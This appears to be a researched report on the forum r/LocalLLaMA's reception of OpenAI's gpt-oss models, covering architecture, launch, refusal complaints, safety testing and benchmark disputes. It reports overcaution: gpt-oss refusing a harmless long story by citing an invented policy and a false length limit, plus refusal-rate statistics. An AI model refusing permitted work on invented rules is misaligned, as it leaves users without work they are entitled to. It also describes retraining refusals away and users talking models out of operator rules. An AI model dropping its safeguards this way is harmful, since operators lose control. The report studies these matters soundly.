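# How r/LocalLLaMA received OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models

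## The forum, OpenAI's record and the release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released two language models called gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training and then uses to compute its output. Many people with an immediate use for such models gather on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own hardware. Its members had long criticised OpenAI as closed, and they met the release with interest, a lot of testing and some ridicule.

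### What the forum is for

The forum takes its name from LLaMA, the model family that Meta released in early 2023, but members now discuss any model they can run themselves. In April 2025 it was among the largest one per cent of forums on Reddit. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2023 that he still trusted roughly two evaluations of language models, one of which was the forum's comment section. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments by about 61,000 commenters from the forum's first two years, and read a sample of 134 posts closely. Their data stop in January 2025, so they cover what members wanted before gpt-oss but not how members received it.

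They wanted privacy, among other things. One member used language models in therapy work and needed to keep patients' words off other people's servers. Others were tired of depending on an API, the paid connection through which a program sends requests to a company's hosted model. A model file on a home disk stays the same until its owner replaces it, but a company can change its hosted model without warning, and one such change broke a member's working setup.

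Whether running models at home saves money is less clear. One member put the cost of processing 8 billion tokens at $20 for electricity at home, compared with $400 for the cheapest API. (Models read and write in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one.) Another calculated that an Apple M4 machine would have to run constantly at full load for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. Home hardware does reliably make each additional experiment nearly free, and members said this was why they tried so many.

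Some members also wanted freedom from a provider's rules. Commercial models go through safety tuning, which trains them to decline requests their developers disallow. Some members wanted models without it for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut." Lee and colleagues found that members rated the danger of misuse low, and that some saw "safety" as a pretext for large companies to get regulators to shut out open competitors. A model promoted for its safety training would face resistance on the forum, whatever its other merits.

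Members disagree about what counts as open. In the strict sense, an open source model comes with what others need to study and rebuild it, including the training code and information about the data. More pragmatic members argue that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model, and they are grateful for weights alone. After GPT-2, OpenAI had little to offer either group. It had published Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text, but it sold its language models only as a hosted service, the arrangement members were trying to get away from.

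### From the "wrong side of history" to August

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had cited security concerns for the company's retreat from open releases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025). That position became harder to defend in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones. On 31 January, six OpenAI leaders took questions on r/OpenAI, a separate forum, as Sherrer (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. When someone asked about releasing weights, Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the reply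 in full.

This report's main record of discussion on r/LocalLLaMA is AI News, a daily newsletter that condenses Reddit, Discord and Twitter. Its issue *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"* (2025) credits a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with writing the recaps. These recaps give a thread's title, comment count and score (upvotes minus downvotes when recorded), which show what drew the forum's attention on a given day. They cannot show how many members held an opinion, because a score measures popularity and not agreement, or what people wrote, because software chose and paraphrased the comments.

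Early that February, AI News (2025) listed a thread titled "Mistral, Qwen, Deepseek" (score 334, 114 comments) that praised one French and two Chinese developers whose models members could download. Some commenters reportedly argued that leading companies keep their weights closed and challengers publish theirs to undercut the leaders, which would mean OpenAI had no reason to publish its own.

On 18 February, Altman asked in a poll on X whether it would be more useful for OpenAI to release a model at the level of o3-mini, its small reasoning model, that would still need a graphics processor (GPU), or the best model it could fit on a phone. The forum's thread about it, "Sam Altman's poll on open sourcing a model..", reached a score of 631 with 214 comments, according to AI News (2025). With 23 hours to go, the phone model led with 62.2 per cent of the votes, and commenters were unhappy about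 it. They wanted the o3-mini option because they thought they could distil it into a phone model themselves by training a smaller model on its outputs. Some thought the poll was a marketing exercise or suspected rigged votes. In a smaller thread, "ClosedAI Next Open Source" (score 119, 27 comments), people predicted that OpenAI would release something obsolete or second-rate to look open.

The vote then shifted, and The Decoder reported that the o3-mini option was leading with about twelve hours left. OpenAI compares the smaller of the two models it released in August to o3-mini, so that model is close to what the forum had asked for.

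By 1 April, Fortune (2025) was treating OpenAI's return to open models as settled. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told the magazine that businesses liked open models because they could move them between clouds, data centres and laptops, and that releasing one might also make OpenAI's paid services more attractive. When OpenAI finally released the models, Willison (2025) called them "long promised" in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* and wondered whether OpenAI had held them back until they could beat the Chinese models released in July.

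### The two models

Both models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. In gpt-oss, the four highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The other experts are idle for that token but must stay in memory because the next one may need them. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model takes up, while active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token, largely determine its speed. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

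| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory OpenAI specifies | 80 GB | 16 GB |

The model files are small for their parameter count because OpenAI stores most of the weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. Volunteers normally do this kind of compression, called quantization, after a release, and Lee and colleagues describe forum members sharing compressed files whose quality nobody had properly measured. OpenAI did the last stage of training with the expert weights already in MXFP4, so the small file is the original version of the model.

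OpenAI also trained the models on its own message layout, the harmony format. It labels every message with its author's role and sorts the model's output into three channels: one for reasoning, one for calls to outside tools and one for the answer the user sees. OpenAI calls correct use of the format critical. For example, a program that runs the models should delete the reasoning from earlier turns before it sends the conversation back to the model. Software that gets this wrong makes the models perform worse, which is a reason for caution about verdicts from the first days, when every program's support for the format was new.

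The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and users can read it in full. OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on this text and advises developers not to show it to their customers, since it can contain invented or harmful material. A line in the instructions sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. When Willison asked gpt-oss-20b on a Mac laptop to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model reasoned for 0.07 seconds on low, 4.4 seconds on medium and almost six minutes on high.

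The licence is Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to modify the models and sell what they make with them. A separate usage policy also applies. OpenAI released the weights, the harmony software and sample code for running the models, but described the training data only as trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. gpt-oss is therefore open-weight but not open source in the strict sense, although its name suggests otherwise.

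### Why a model of this size can run at home

To produce each token, a computer must move the weights it needs from memory to the processor. Lee, Li and Widder note in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) that on home machines this transfer often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Dividing memory bandwidth by the amount of data moved per token therefore gives a ceiling on tokens per second.

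An ordinary desktop without a large graphics card can run gpt-oss-120b. At 4.25 bits each, the model's 117 billion parameters take up about 62 GB, which fits in memory that a hobbyist can buy. Only 5.1 billion of them, or 2.7 GB, are active for each token. Two channels of DDR4-3200 memory are rated at 51 GB a second, which limits generation to about 19 tokens a second. A conventional model of the same size would have to read all 62 GB for each token and would generate less than one token a second.

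One forum user reported 5 tokens a second on a machine of this kind. Much of the gap arises because the estimate treats every parameter as compressed, when only the experts are. OpenAI's breakdown puts 114.7 billion parameters in the experts, which leaves about 2.1 billion for attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) and the tables that turn text into numbers and back. If those 2.1 billion remain at 16 bits, the whole model comes to 60.7 GiB, almost exactly the published size.

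Each token requires reading four of the 128 experts in each layer, which together have 3.6 billion parameters and take up 1.9 GB. Attention and the output table add only 1.5 billion parameters, little over one per cent of the model, but at two bytes each these take up 3.1 GB, more than half of the data read. The total is 5 GB per token, which lowers the ceiling from 19 tokens a second to about 10.

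The remaining factor of two has several likely causes. Memory seldom reaches its rated speed. The processor also has to unpack the four-bit numbers and reread its stored record of the conversation, which grows as the chat goes on. On a machine with 64 GiB, the model leaves about 3 GiB for everything else, so the system may start reading data from disk. According to AI News, members in a February thread about running models from ordinary memory, "Paradigm shift?" (532, 159 comments), blamed slow results on empty memory slots, idle processor cores and slow storage.

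Five tokens a second is tolerable for reading an answer as it appears, but with a reasoning model, 2,000 tokens of chain of thought would delay the answer by almost seven minutes. The same arithmetic gives the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, a ceiling of about 14 tokens a second on that desktop. This is a smaller gain than its size suggests, because it doesn't have that many fewer active parameters. Its advantage is that it fits in 16 GB of memory, so it can run on faster hardware. Willison measured 39 to 55 tokens a second on the Mac, with about 12 GB of memory in use.

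A modest graphics card raises the big model's ceiling to about 27 if it holds attention and the output table, because ordinary memory then has to supply only the 1.9 GB of experts. Members had just gained an easy way to do this. A thread in AI News' *They put the Open back in OpenAI!* (2025), the newsletter's launch-day issue, announced a new setting in the program llama.cpp that keeps a chosen number of layers' experts in ordinary memory (262, 65 comments). Before that, users had to write complicated text patterns to select the right weights.

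### Launch day

llama.cpp is the program on which much of the forum depends. The developer Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors, and the popular applications Ollama and LM Studio use it underneath. A model that llama.cpp cannot load is out of reach for many members, so they were watching its code before the announcement: "GPT-OSS today?" (289, 67 comments) pointed to a nearly finished change that would add support. The maintainers merged it the same day. Willison counted 48 commits touching 83 files.

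In a second thread, "Llama.cpp: Add GPT-OSS" (310, 60 comments), people reportedly asked whether OpenAI was doing any of this work itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists llama.cpp among the partners it worked with before launch but does not say who wrote what. In their llama.cpp study, Lee and colleagues found that model owners had contributed only 6.7 per cent of the work across the 69 model families with at least five merged changes. They name seven companies that contributed anything, and OpenAI is not one of them.

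The announcement thread, "OpenAI released their open-weight models!!!", had a score of 1,124 and 375 comments when AI News recorded it. A thread in the same issue about Kitten TTS, a speech model small enough for a Raspberry Pi, scored higher (1,752) but had fewer comments (257). According to the AI News recap, some commenters joked that OpenAI had gone from closed to half closed, while others, including critics of the company, were surprised by how good the models were. In the thread about the download page (score 342, 87 comments), members welcomed the Apache licence, having feared a more restrictive one, and noted that nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed the benchmark results.

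The complaints began the same day, in the forum's slang. Users call a model "benchmaxxed" when its developer has trained it to score well on known tests and it is weak outside them. They soon linked this suspicion to synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. On Twitter, one developer was already guessing that gpt-oss had learned mainly from such data. "Safetymaxxed" means tuned for safety at the expense of everything else, and by the evening it was in a thread title, "gpt-oss-120b is safetymaxxed" (349, 122 comments). Users were accusing the model of over-refusal, which means declining requests that the developer's own rules permit.

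## The complaint about refusals

The thread "OpenAI, I don't feel SAFE ENOUGH", a meme about OpenAI's emphasis on safety, had a score of 1,444 by 6 August, according to AI News' *not much happened today* (2025). That was about 300 more than the gpt-oss announcement a day earlier, although the thread had far fewer comments (140). The replies were reportedly mostly more jokes, and the recap's only technical point is that the model's training data ends in June 2024.

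Other threads mixed the joke with a claim. Under another meme, "Safemaxxed for your safety!" (369, 24 comments), people reportedly predicted that OpenAI would eventually apply the rules of the strictest country it does business in, and advised one another to keep copies of less restricted models. "I FEEL SO SAFE! THANK YOU SO MUCH OPENAI!" (241, 39 comments) sounds like a complaint about refusals, but according to AI News (2025), the person who posted it was unhappy that the model knew less and coded worse than a similarly sized model from GLM, a Chinese family. Counting refusals cannot settle that claim about ability.

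The launch-day thread "gpt-oss-120b is safetymaxxed" came closest to offering evidence. It opened with what seems to have been a benchmark chart, which at least one commenter reportedly trusted more than most benchmarks. The thread had about one comment for every three points, a much higher ratio than the memes. In "How did you enjoy the experience so far?" (341 points, 24 comments), the top commenter reportedly found gpt-oss strong in science and code analysis but compared it to someone in OpenAI's human resources department.

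The complaint behind the jokes is that gpt-oss refuses too many requests. Checking this requires knowing how often the model declines requests and whether OpenAI's rules permit the requests it declines.

### How a refusal arises

OpenAI first filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its study of how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss. Filtering leaves gaps in what a model knows, but it does not teach the model to refuse requests.

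The refusals come from a later training stage that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model learns the company's safety policies directly and reasons about what they require. Requests don't include the text of the policies, so the model has to recall it from its weights.

When a request looks doubtful, the model typically restates it in its chain of thought, checks for a policy that might apply, and then answers, partly answers or refuses. Users running gpt-oss on their own computers could read all of this reasoning, including deliberation about OpenAI's rules, which sometimes appeared for requests that had nothing to do with safety.

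OpenAI had warned that the model can invent material in its chain of thought, so the rules users read there were not always OpenAI's policy. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes a user whose model had made up a rule against simulating "a specific named brain scan". A rule in the chain of thought may therefore be one that OpenAI wrote, a garbled version of one, or entirely made up.

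### A story that was too long

A harmless request provides an example of this process. Theodophilus, in *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran gpt-oss-120b on a private server with ten graphics cards. Theodophilus set the reasoning effort to high and asked for a 40,000-token fantasy story in one go. The instructions gave the maximum response length as 131,072 tokens, the limit in OpenAI's documentation and more than three times the length of the story.

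The model reasoned for two minutes. It found "no explicit disallowed content" but then cited a policy on "Excessively Long Output", under which the assistant should politely decline requests for more than about 5,000 characters. It wrote that this was not the exact wording and gave another version, about texts of 100 pages. It also cited a ChatGPT limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and estimated the story at 300,000 words, about ten times too many. It then replied that its output window was too small and offered to write the story in parts.

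This is over-refusal by the definition above. The request was harmless, the user had set no such limit, and the reason the model gave was false according to OpenAI's documentation. The model's offer to write in parts only softens the refusal. One reply defended the model by arguing that nobody would read hundreds of pages and that every AI request harms the planet. Those might be reasons for OpenAI to set a lower limit, but the limit it documented was 131,072 tokens.

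Theodophilus concluded that OpenAI had left in policies from an older model. The shifting wording suggests that the model could instead have been assembling a plausible rule from what it had learned about ChatGPT. A chain of thought cannot show which explanation is right. When Theodophilus reworded the prompts, the model sometimes tried and wrote about 15,000 tokens of decent prose, so lack of ability does not fully explain the refusals.

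Some cases are harder to classify as refusals. One user quoted by thezvi typed in lines from "Gangsta's Paradise", and gpt-oss suggested many other songs but never named the right one. It may have been avoiding copyrighted lyrics, or it may not have known the song well.

### How often gpt-oss refuses

The first figure to circulate came from SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious texts. Its topics include political criticism, civil rights, protest and national symbols, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*. Another language model classifies the responses as complete, evasive or refused. The day after the release, VentureBeat reported that gpt-oss-120b had complied with just under 40 per cent of the requests, which put it near the bottom of comparable open models.

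In a later analysis of 269 models, SpeechMap found an average score of about 64 per cent. Its developer also found that most candidate judge models agreed with the original judge's classifications on slightly less than 80 per cent of a test set. But when the project replaced its judge, the average hardly changed and no model's score for complete answers moved by more than 11 points. gpt-oss-120b was at least 24 points below the average, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain its low score.

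Open weights do not require such caution either. Mistral 3 Large, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, reached 98.1 per cent. SpeechMap ranked OpenAI 16th of 19 developers across their recent models. Some closed models were stricter than gpt-oss, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, at 21 per cent under the new judge.

SpeechMap counts every refusal against a model, whether or not the developer's rules permit the requested text. It therefore measures how restrictive a model is, which is useful to members who want no provider's rules at all. It measures over-refusal only where OpenAI's rules permit the requested text.

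OpenAI's own tests instead covered requests that its policies forbid. Another model graded each response, and the score is the share that were not unsafe. On the older and easier test, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 0.967 in every category. On a harder set of longer conversations, its scores ranged from 0.692 for non-violent illicit requests to 0.967 for sexual content involving minors. It beat OpenAI's closed model o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories and tied in one. These results show that the safety tuning worked, but not how often the model refused permitted requests. Neither table includes that figure, and a model that refused every message would get a perfect score on both tests.

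The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is mainly about another open-weight model, has the best measurement of refusals in ordinary use. That model's developers sampled 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations from which toxic prompts had already been removed. They kept only single English prompts of at most 5,000 words, and a language model judged the responses.

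| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.3% | 93.6% |
| Beam | 2.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.0% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 96.5% |

gpt-oss-120b refused about one prompt in 23, roughly twice as many as Beam and two and a half times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of those refusals may have been right, because the filtered collection can still contain harmful prompts. All the models received the same prompts, however, so the difference between them reflects where their developers drew the line. The other models in the table are newer than gpt-oss, and the comparison does not show how it ranked among its rivals in August 2025.

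In a blog post promoting its platform for evaluating models, Oumi (2025) also reported frequent refusals of harmless instructions and suspected that OpenAI had optimised too heavily for safety.

Refusals also depend heavily on the subject. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused their cybersecurity tasks but almost always refused long-form questions about creating biological threats. The memes could seem accurate to someone who wanted political satire but baffling to someone who mainly wanted help with code.

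### OpenAI's case for caution

When a hosted model causes trouble, its owner can change it or cut off a user. OpenAI pointed out that once it releases a model's weights, it can no longer add safeguards or revoke access. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, it therefore tried to find out how much harm an altered version could do. Developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues argue that this practice has a serious flaw, because a determined attacker will not use the released version.

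They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe prompts, without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on puzzles from hacking competitions.

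They compared the results with those of o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, and in biology also with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, as their benchmark. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it.

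In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

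The extra training barely improved hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model failed every task without hints. Most failures were general, such as giving up on promising approaches too early or mismanaging time.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models that anyone could already download. This conclusion is strengthened by the fact that the researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they probably underestimated what its rivals could do if misused. But they used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try putting the filtered biology documents back, so a better attacker might get further. They also acknowledged that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually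 reach a dangerous level. thezvi made the same objection more forcefully.

OpenAI had the method reviewed externally by SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was still not convinced that OpenAI had ruled out serious risk. AI News reported in one line that the concern was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to thezvi's fuller account, Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biological tests but saw a chance of about 25 per cent that people would later judge the model to have been at the "High" level. That is a substantial doubt about a model that nobody can recall, though Greenblatt thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

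### Do removable refusals protect anyone?

Many on the forum would object that anyone with bad intentions can train the refusals away, so only ordinary users have to put up with them. OpenAI's study supports much of this. Its researchers removed the refusals, and the company decided to release the model partly because even the retrained version seemed safe enough. If that judgement is right, the release is acceptable without the refusals, which would not stop the attacker the researchers imagined anyway.

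Lack of skill may not stop an attacker, because once one person has retrained the model, others can download the result. Altered versions with fewer refusals did appear, and a participant in Theodophilus's discussion found that one behaved better with long requests, although it still generated text doubting that it had enough room.

The objection goes too far in claiming that refusals affect only ordinary users and benefit nobody. Many people use an open-weight model through a website or app that someone else runs, and they cannot retrain it. Built-in refusals are a useful default for the company running that service. They can matter when the user is the person at risk. In conversations where someone intended self-harm, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.950 on OpenAI's harder test, compared with 0.862 for o4-mini.

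Operators have another reason to want built-in refusals. They can write their own rules into the system message, the instructions that come before a conversation, but gpt-oss follows these rules less reliably than o4-mini does. When a user in a test tried to talk the model out of such a rule, gpt-oss-120b kept to it 78 per cent of the time and o4-mini 92 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that this might make it harder for developers to prevent misuse through the system message alone.

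thezvi defended strict defaults on the grounds that a developer who gives users more ways to attack a model must either make its defences more annoying or give up on them early, as most developers of open models do. That can justify firm refusals about weapons. It does not justify refusing to write a long fantasy story, which protects nobody on a private server or a public one.

One commenter in the "safetymaxxed" thread reportedly had the opposite worry, that publishing a heavily safety-tuned model would let attackers study its defences and use the findings against closed models. The same access helps people trying to repair those defences. At launch, OpenAI offered outsiders $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks in the models.

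### Letting users write the policy

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of both models that check whether content breaks a policy written by the user and show their reasoning. A gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find reviews that look fake. Anyone can change the rules by editing the policy text, without retraining the model.

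OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool that it had trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. In a test that required correct decisions under several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the original gpt-oss models and OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, it did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI cautioned that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow for large volumes of content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate.

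The design addresses one cause of the problem in the story example. The model is given the text of the policy, so it does not have to recall it, and a user can check the model's reasoning against that text. The design also lets users set the rules, which many forum members wanted. A developer could use this model to enforce only their own rules on a less restricted one, but would have to run both models.

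But gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier for moderating content, and most of the complaints came from people who wanted a model to write or answer something. Its release did not change the original gpt-oss models' refusals, and Theodophilus would still need another model to write the story.

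## The dispute over benchmark scores

Forum members also doubted that gpt-oss was as capable as OpenAI said. They argued mostly about test scores, and much of that argument was about how people had run the tests. Newer models have since overtaken every model in those 2025 comparisons, but the scores help to show whether the complaints were fair at the time.

### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI said that gpt-oss-120b came close to its closed model o4-mini, and it compared gpt-oss-20b to the older o3-mini. OpenAI's model card includes these scores, in per cent:

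| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | gpt-oss-20b | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 80.1 | 81.4 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 90.0 | 93.0 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 62.4 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.8 | 23.4 | 6.7 | not given |

The first three rows, with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, fit the claim reasonably well. The models did worse on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand questions that they had to answer without web access. gpt-oss-120b got 78 per cent wrong and left only about 5 per cent unanswered, so it rarely declined to answer when it didn't know. o4-mini was little better, with 75 per cent wrong. OpenAI said that smaller models know less and hallucinate more, meaning that they state false things as fact.

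Altman made a stronger claim than the one in the model card. He said in an announcement, which thezvi reproduced, that OpenAI believed gpt-oss was "the best and most usable open model in the world". Forum members could compare it with many Chinese models.

### The Aider scores

On 6 August, the day after the release, AI News recorded a thread whose title began "GPT-OSS looks more like a publicity stunt" (661, 183 comments). The poster cited new independent test results and apparently opened with a chart of coding scores. The disputed numbers came from Aider Polyglot, a test of 225 programming exercises. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails an exercise is shown the errors and given a second attempt, and the main score is the share of exercises solved within two attempts.

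gpt-oss-120b scored 41.8 per cent. Kimi K2 had 59.1, DeepSeek-R1 had 56.9 and the much smaller Qwen3 32B had 40.0, as AI News reported from Twitter. Commenters on the forum reportedly pointed out that the R1 figure belonged to an old version and that the current one, R1-0528, scored 71.4. That correction made gpt-oss look worse. Others said that GLM 4.5 Air beat it at a similar size, and that a Qwen coding model with only 30 billion parameters reached about 52.

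Some commenters defended gpt-oss-120b on practical grounds. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and R1 has 671 billion, so neither is practical on an ordinary desktop. Qwen3 32B reportedly takes up about as much memory as gpt-oss-120b, which is true if it is left uncompressed at 16 bits per parameter. Even at four bits, the computer has to read about 17 GB for every token, because all of Qwen3 32B's parameters are active. On the DDR4 desktop described earlier, that means at most three tokens a second, while a forum user reported five for gpt-oss-120b.

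OpenAI had already published a similar result, although the thread's title implied that outsiders had uncovered something. OpenAI's model card gives gpt-oss-120b 44.4 per cent on Aider Polyglot at high effort, 34.2 at medium and 24.0 at low. The difference between 44.4 and 41.8 is six exercises. However, OpenAI put the figure in a long table and left it out of its charts, which showed coding tests where the model did better.

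A wider set of tests gave more favorable results on the same day. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) combined several tests into one index, on which gpt-oss-120b scored 58 and gpt-oss-20b scored 48. The larger model beat o3-mini but trailed o4-mini and two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 (59) and Qwen3 235B (64). It almost matched R1 with a file less than a tenth of the size. Artificial Analysis also found no particular area of weakness, which makes the Aider result look odd.

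Liang (2025), who tested gpt-oss-120b for the evaluation tool 16x Eval, ranked it above Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder at programming. The ranking was based on five tasks, far too few to overturn the results of a test with 225, but it was another sign that results depended on who ran the model and how.

### What members found by hand

Members also tested the models with their own questions. In "How did you enjoy the experience so far?", the commenter who likened gpt-oss to someone in human resources compared both models with Qwen's 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and GLM 4.5 Air. They reportedly thought gpt-oss-20b was as good as any model its size on black holes, quantum mechanics and the odds of spells working in Dungeons & Dragons. It could also decode text in base64, binary or rot13 (a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places), and even text encoded with two of these in turn, if the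 user told it so. It beat the Qwen model at some of the decoding.

gpt-oss-20b did less well at reasoning about code. It failed the harder part of a question about two ways for a program to calculate derivatives. It competently described some functions for arithmetic with continued fractions but did not identify them exactly. The larger gpt-oss model reportedly had similar trouble, and only GLM 4.5 Air succeeded without hints. The questions came from one person, and the machine-written recap muddles some model names, so the results are better evidence of what impressed members than of how the models ranked.

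AI News (2025) describes another hands-on test, from a thread the same week that was otherwise hostile to OpenAI. A commenter had gpt-oss-120b rewrite about 500 sexually explicit prompts into clean ones. The model reportedly removed or kept exactly the terms it was told to and refused only once. Commenters there recommended it for business text but not for programming.

### Faulty setups

Software has to pass conversations to gpt-oss in the harmony format, or the model receives input unlike anything it saw in training and its answers get worse. OpenAI published a library for producing this format, but most programs instead use a chat template, a short script that comes with the model files, according to Unsloth's guide. (Unsloth makes tools for running and retraining open models.)

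A Hugging Face discussion, *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, describes a template that listed a channel for tool calls even when the model had no tools. The user who reported it said this small error broke nearly every task that didn't involve tools. Volunteers corrected several template and precision errors in the first days, and some of Unsloth's fixes went into OpenAI's official files.

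A week after the release, a member announced that the corrections had brought gpt-oss-120b's disputed Aider score to 68.4 per cent at high effort, in a thread that began "Unsloth fixes chat_template (again)" (131, 43 comments). AI News (2025) also recorded results for the other effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | OpenAI's model card | Forum test with the new template |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.0% | 38.2% |
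| Medium | 34.2% | 50.7% |
| High | 44.4% | 68.4% |

A score of 68.4 per cent would have put gpt-oss-120b ahead of Kimi K2 and the old R1, and three points behind the new R1. The high setting used about ten times as many tokens as the low one, and the test took six machines two days. It is still unclear why OpenAI got only 44.4, since it presumably used its own format correctly. OpenAI reported "pass@1" results, which normally means a single try, while Aider's main score allows two. That could explain part of the difference, but the model card doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

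The thread about the fix had a Reddit score of 131, about a fifth of the score of the "publicity stunt" thread, so many people who saw the first benchmark result probably never saw the second.

A hosting company can also run a model at the wrong reasoning effort without the user noticing. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort through different hosts. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, six of the hosts scored 93.3 per cent and Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0. Azure was running old software that ignored the effort setting and used medium for every request. OpenAI reports the same score, 80.0, for medium effort without tools. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure scored 93.3 too. Lower effort makes answers worse but quicker, so a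 user could easily have mistaken this fault for a fast but mediocre model.

Other providers' settings also affected quality. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of models, scored 36.7 per cent on the same test. Amazon scored 83.3 at first and 80.0 in a later run, for reasons still unknown. Thezvi reported that gpt-oss-120b's score on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, rose from 35.5 to 40.2 per cent when the tester switched hosts. Scores also varied when people ran the models on their own hardware. In security tests of gpt-oss-20b, Durner found gaps of ten percentage points or more between a consumer graphics card and a server card, each with different software.

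The complaint about Ollama was about speed. Gerganov, who started llama.cpp, said Ollama's modified copy of the underlying code was inefficient at MXFP4 calculations and attention sinks, both of which gpt-oss needs. Attention sinks allow part of the attention mechanism to ignore every token. LM Studio used the original code and ran much faster. Inefficient code of this kind does the same calculation more slowly, so it should not make the answers worse.

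Missing tools can also lower a model's score. On the public SWE-bench leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b scored 26 per cent, compared with OpenAI's figure of 62.4 per cent. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) traced the gap to the harness, the program that connects a model to tools such as a file editor. The logs showed 860 calls to apply_patch, an editing tool the harness did not have. The model had learned to use that tool in training, so the calls were not hallucinations, though they looked like them.

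OpenAI had not published its harness or a full list of the tools. Mavrin identified the tools by giving gpt-oss-20b snippets of reasoning with no tools defined and recording which ones it tried to call. The model called them reliably when Mavrin defined them in the system message, but not when the definitions were in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation advises putting them.

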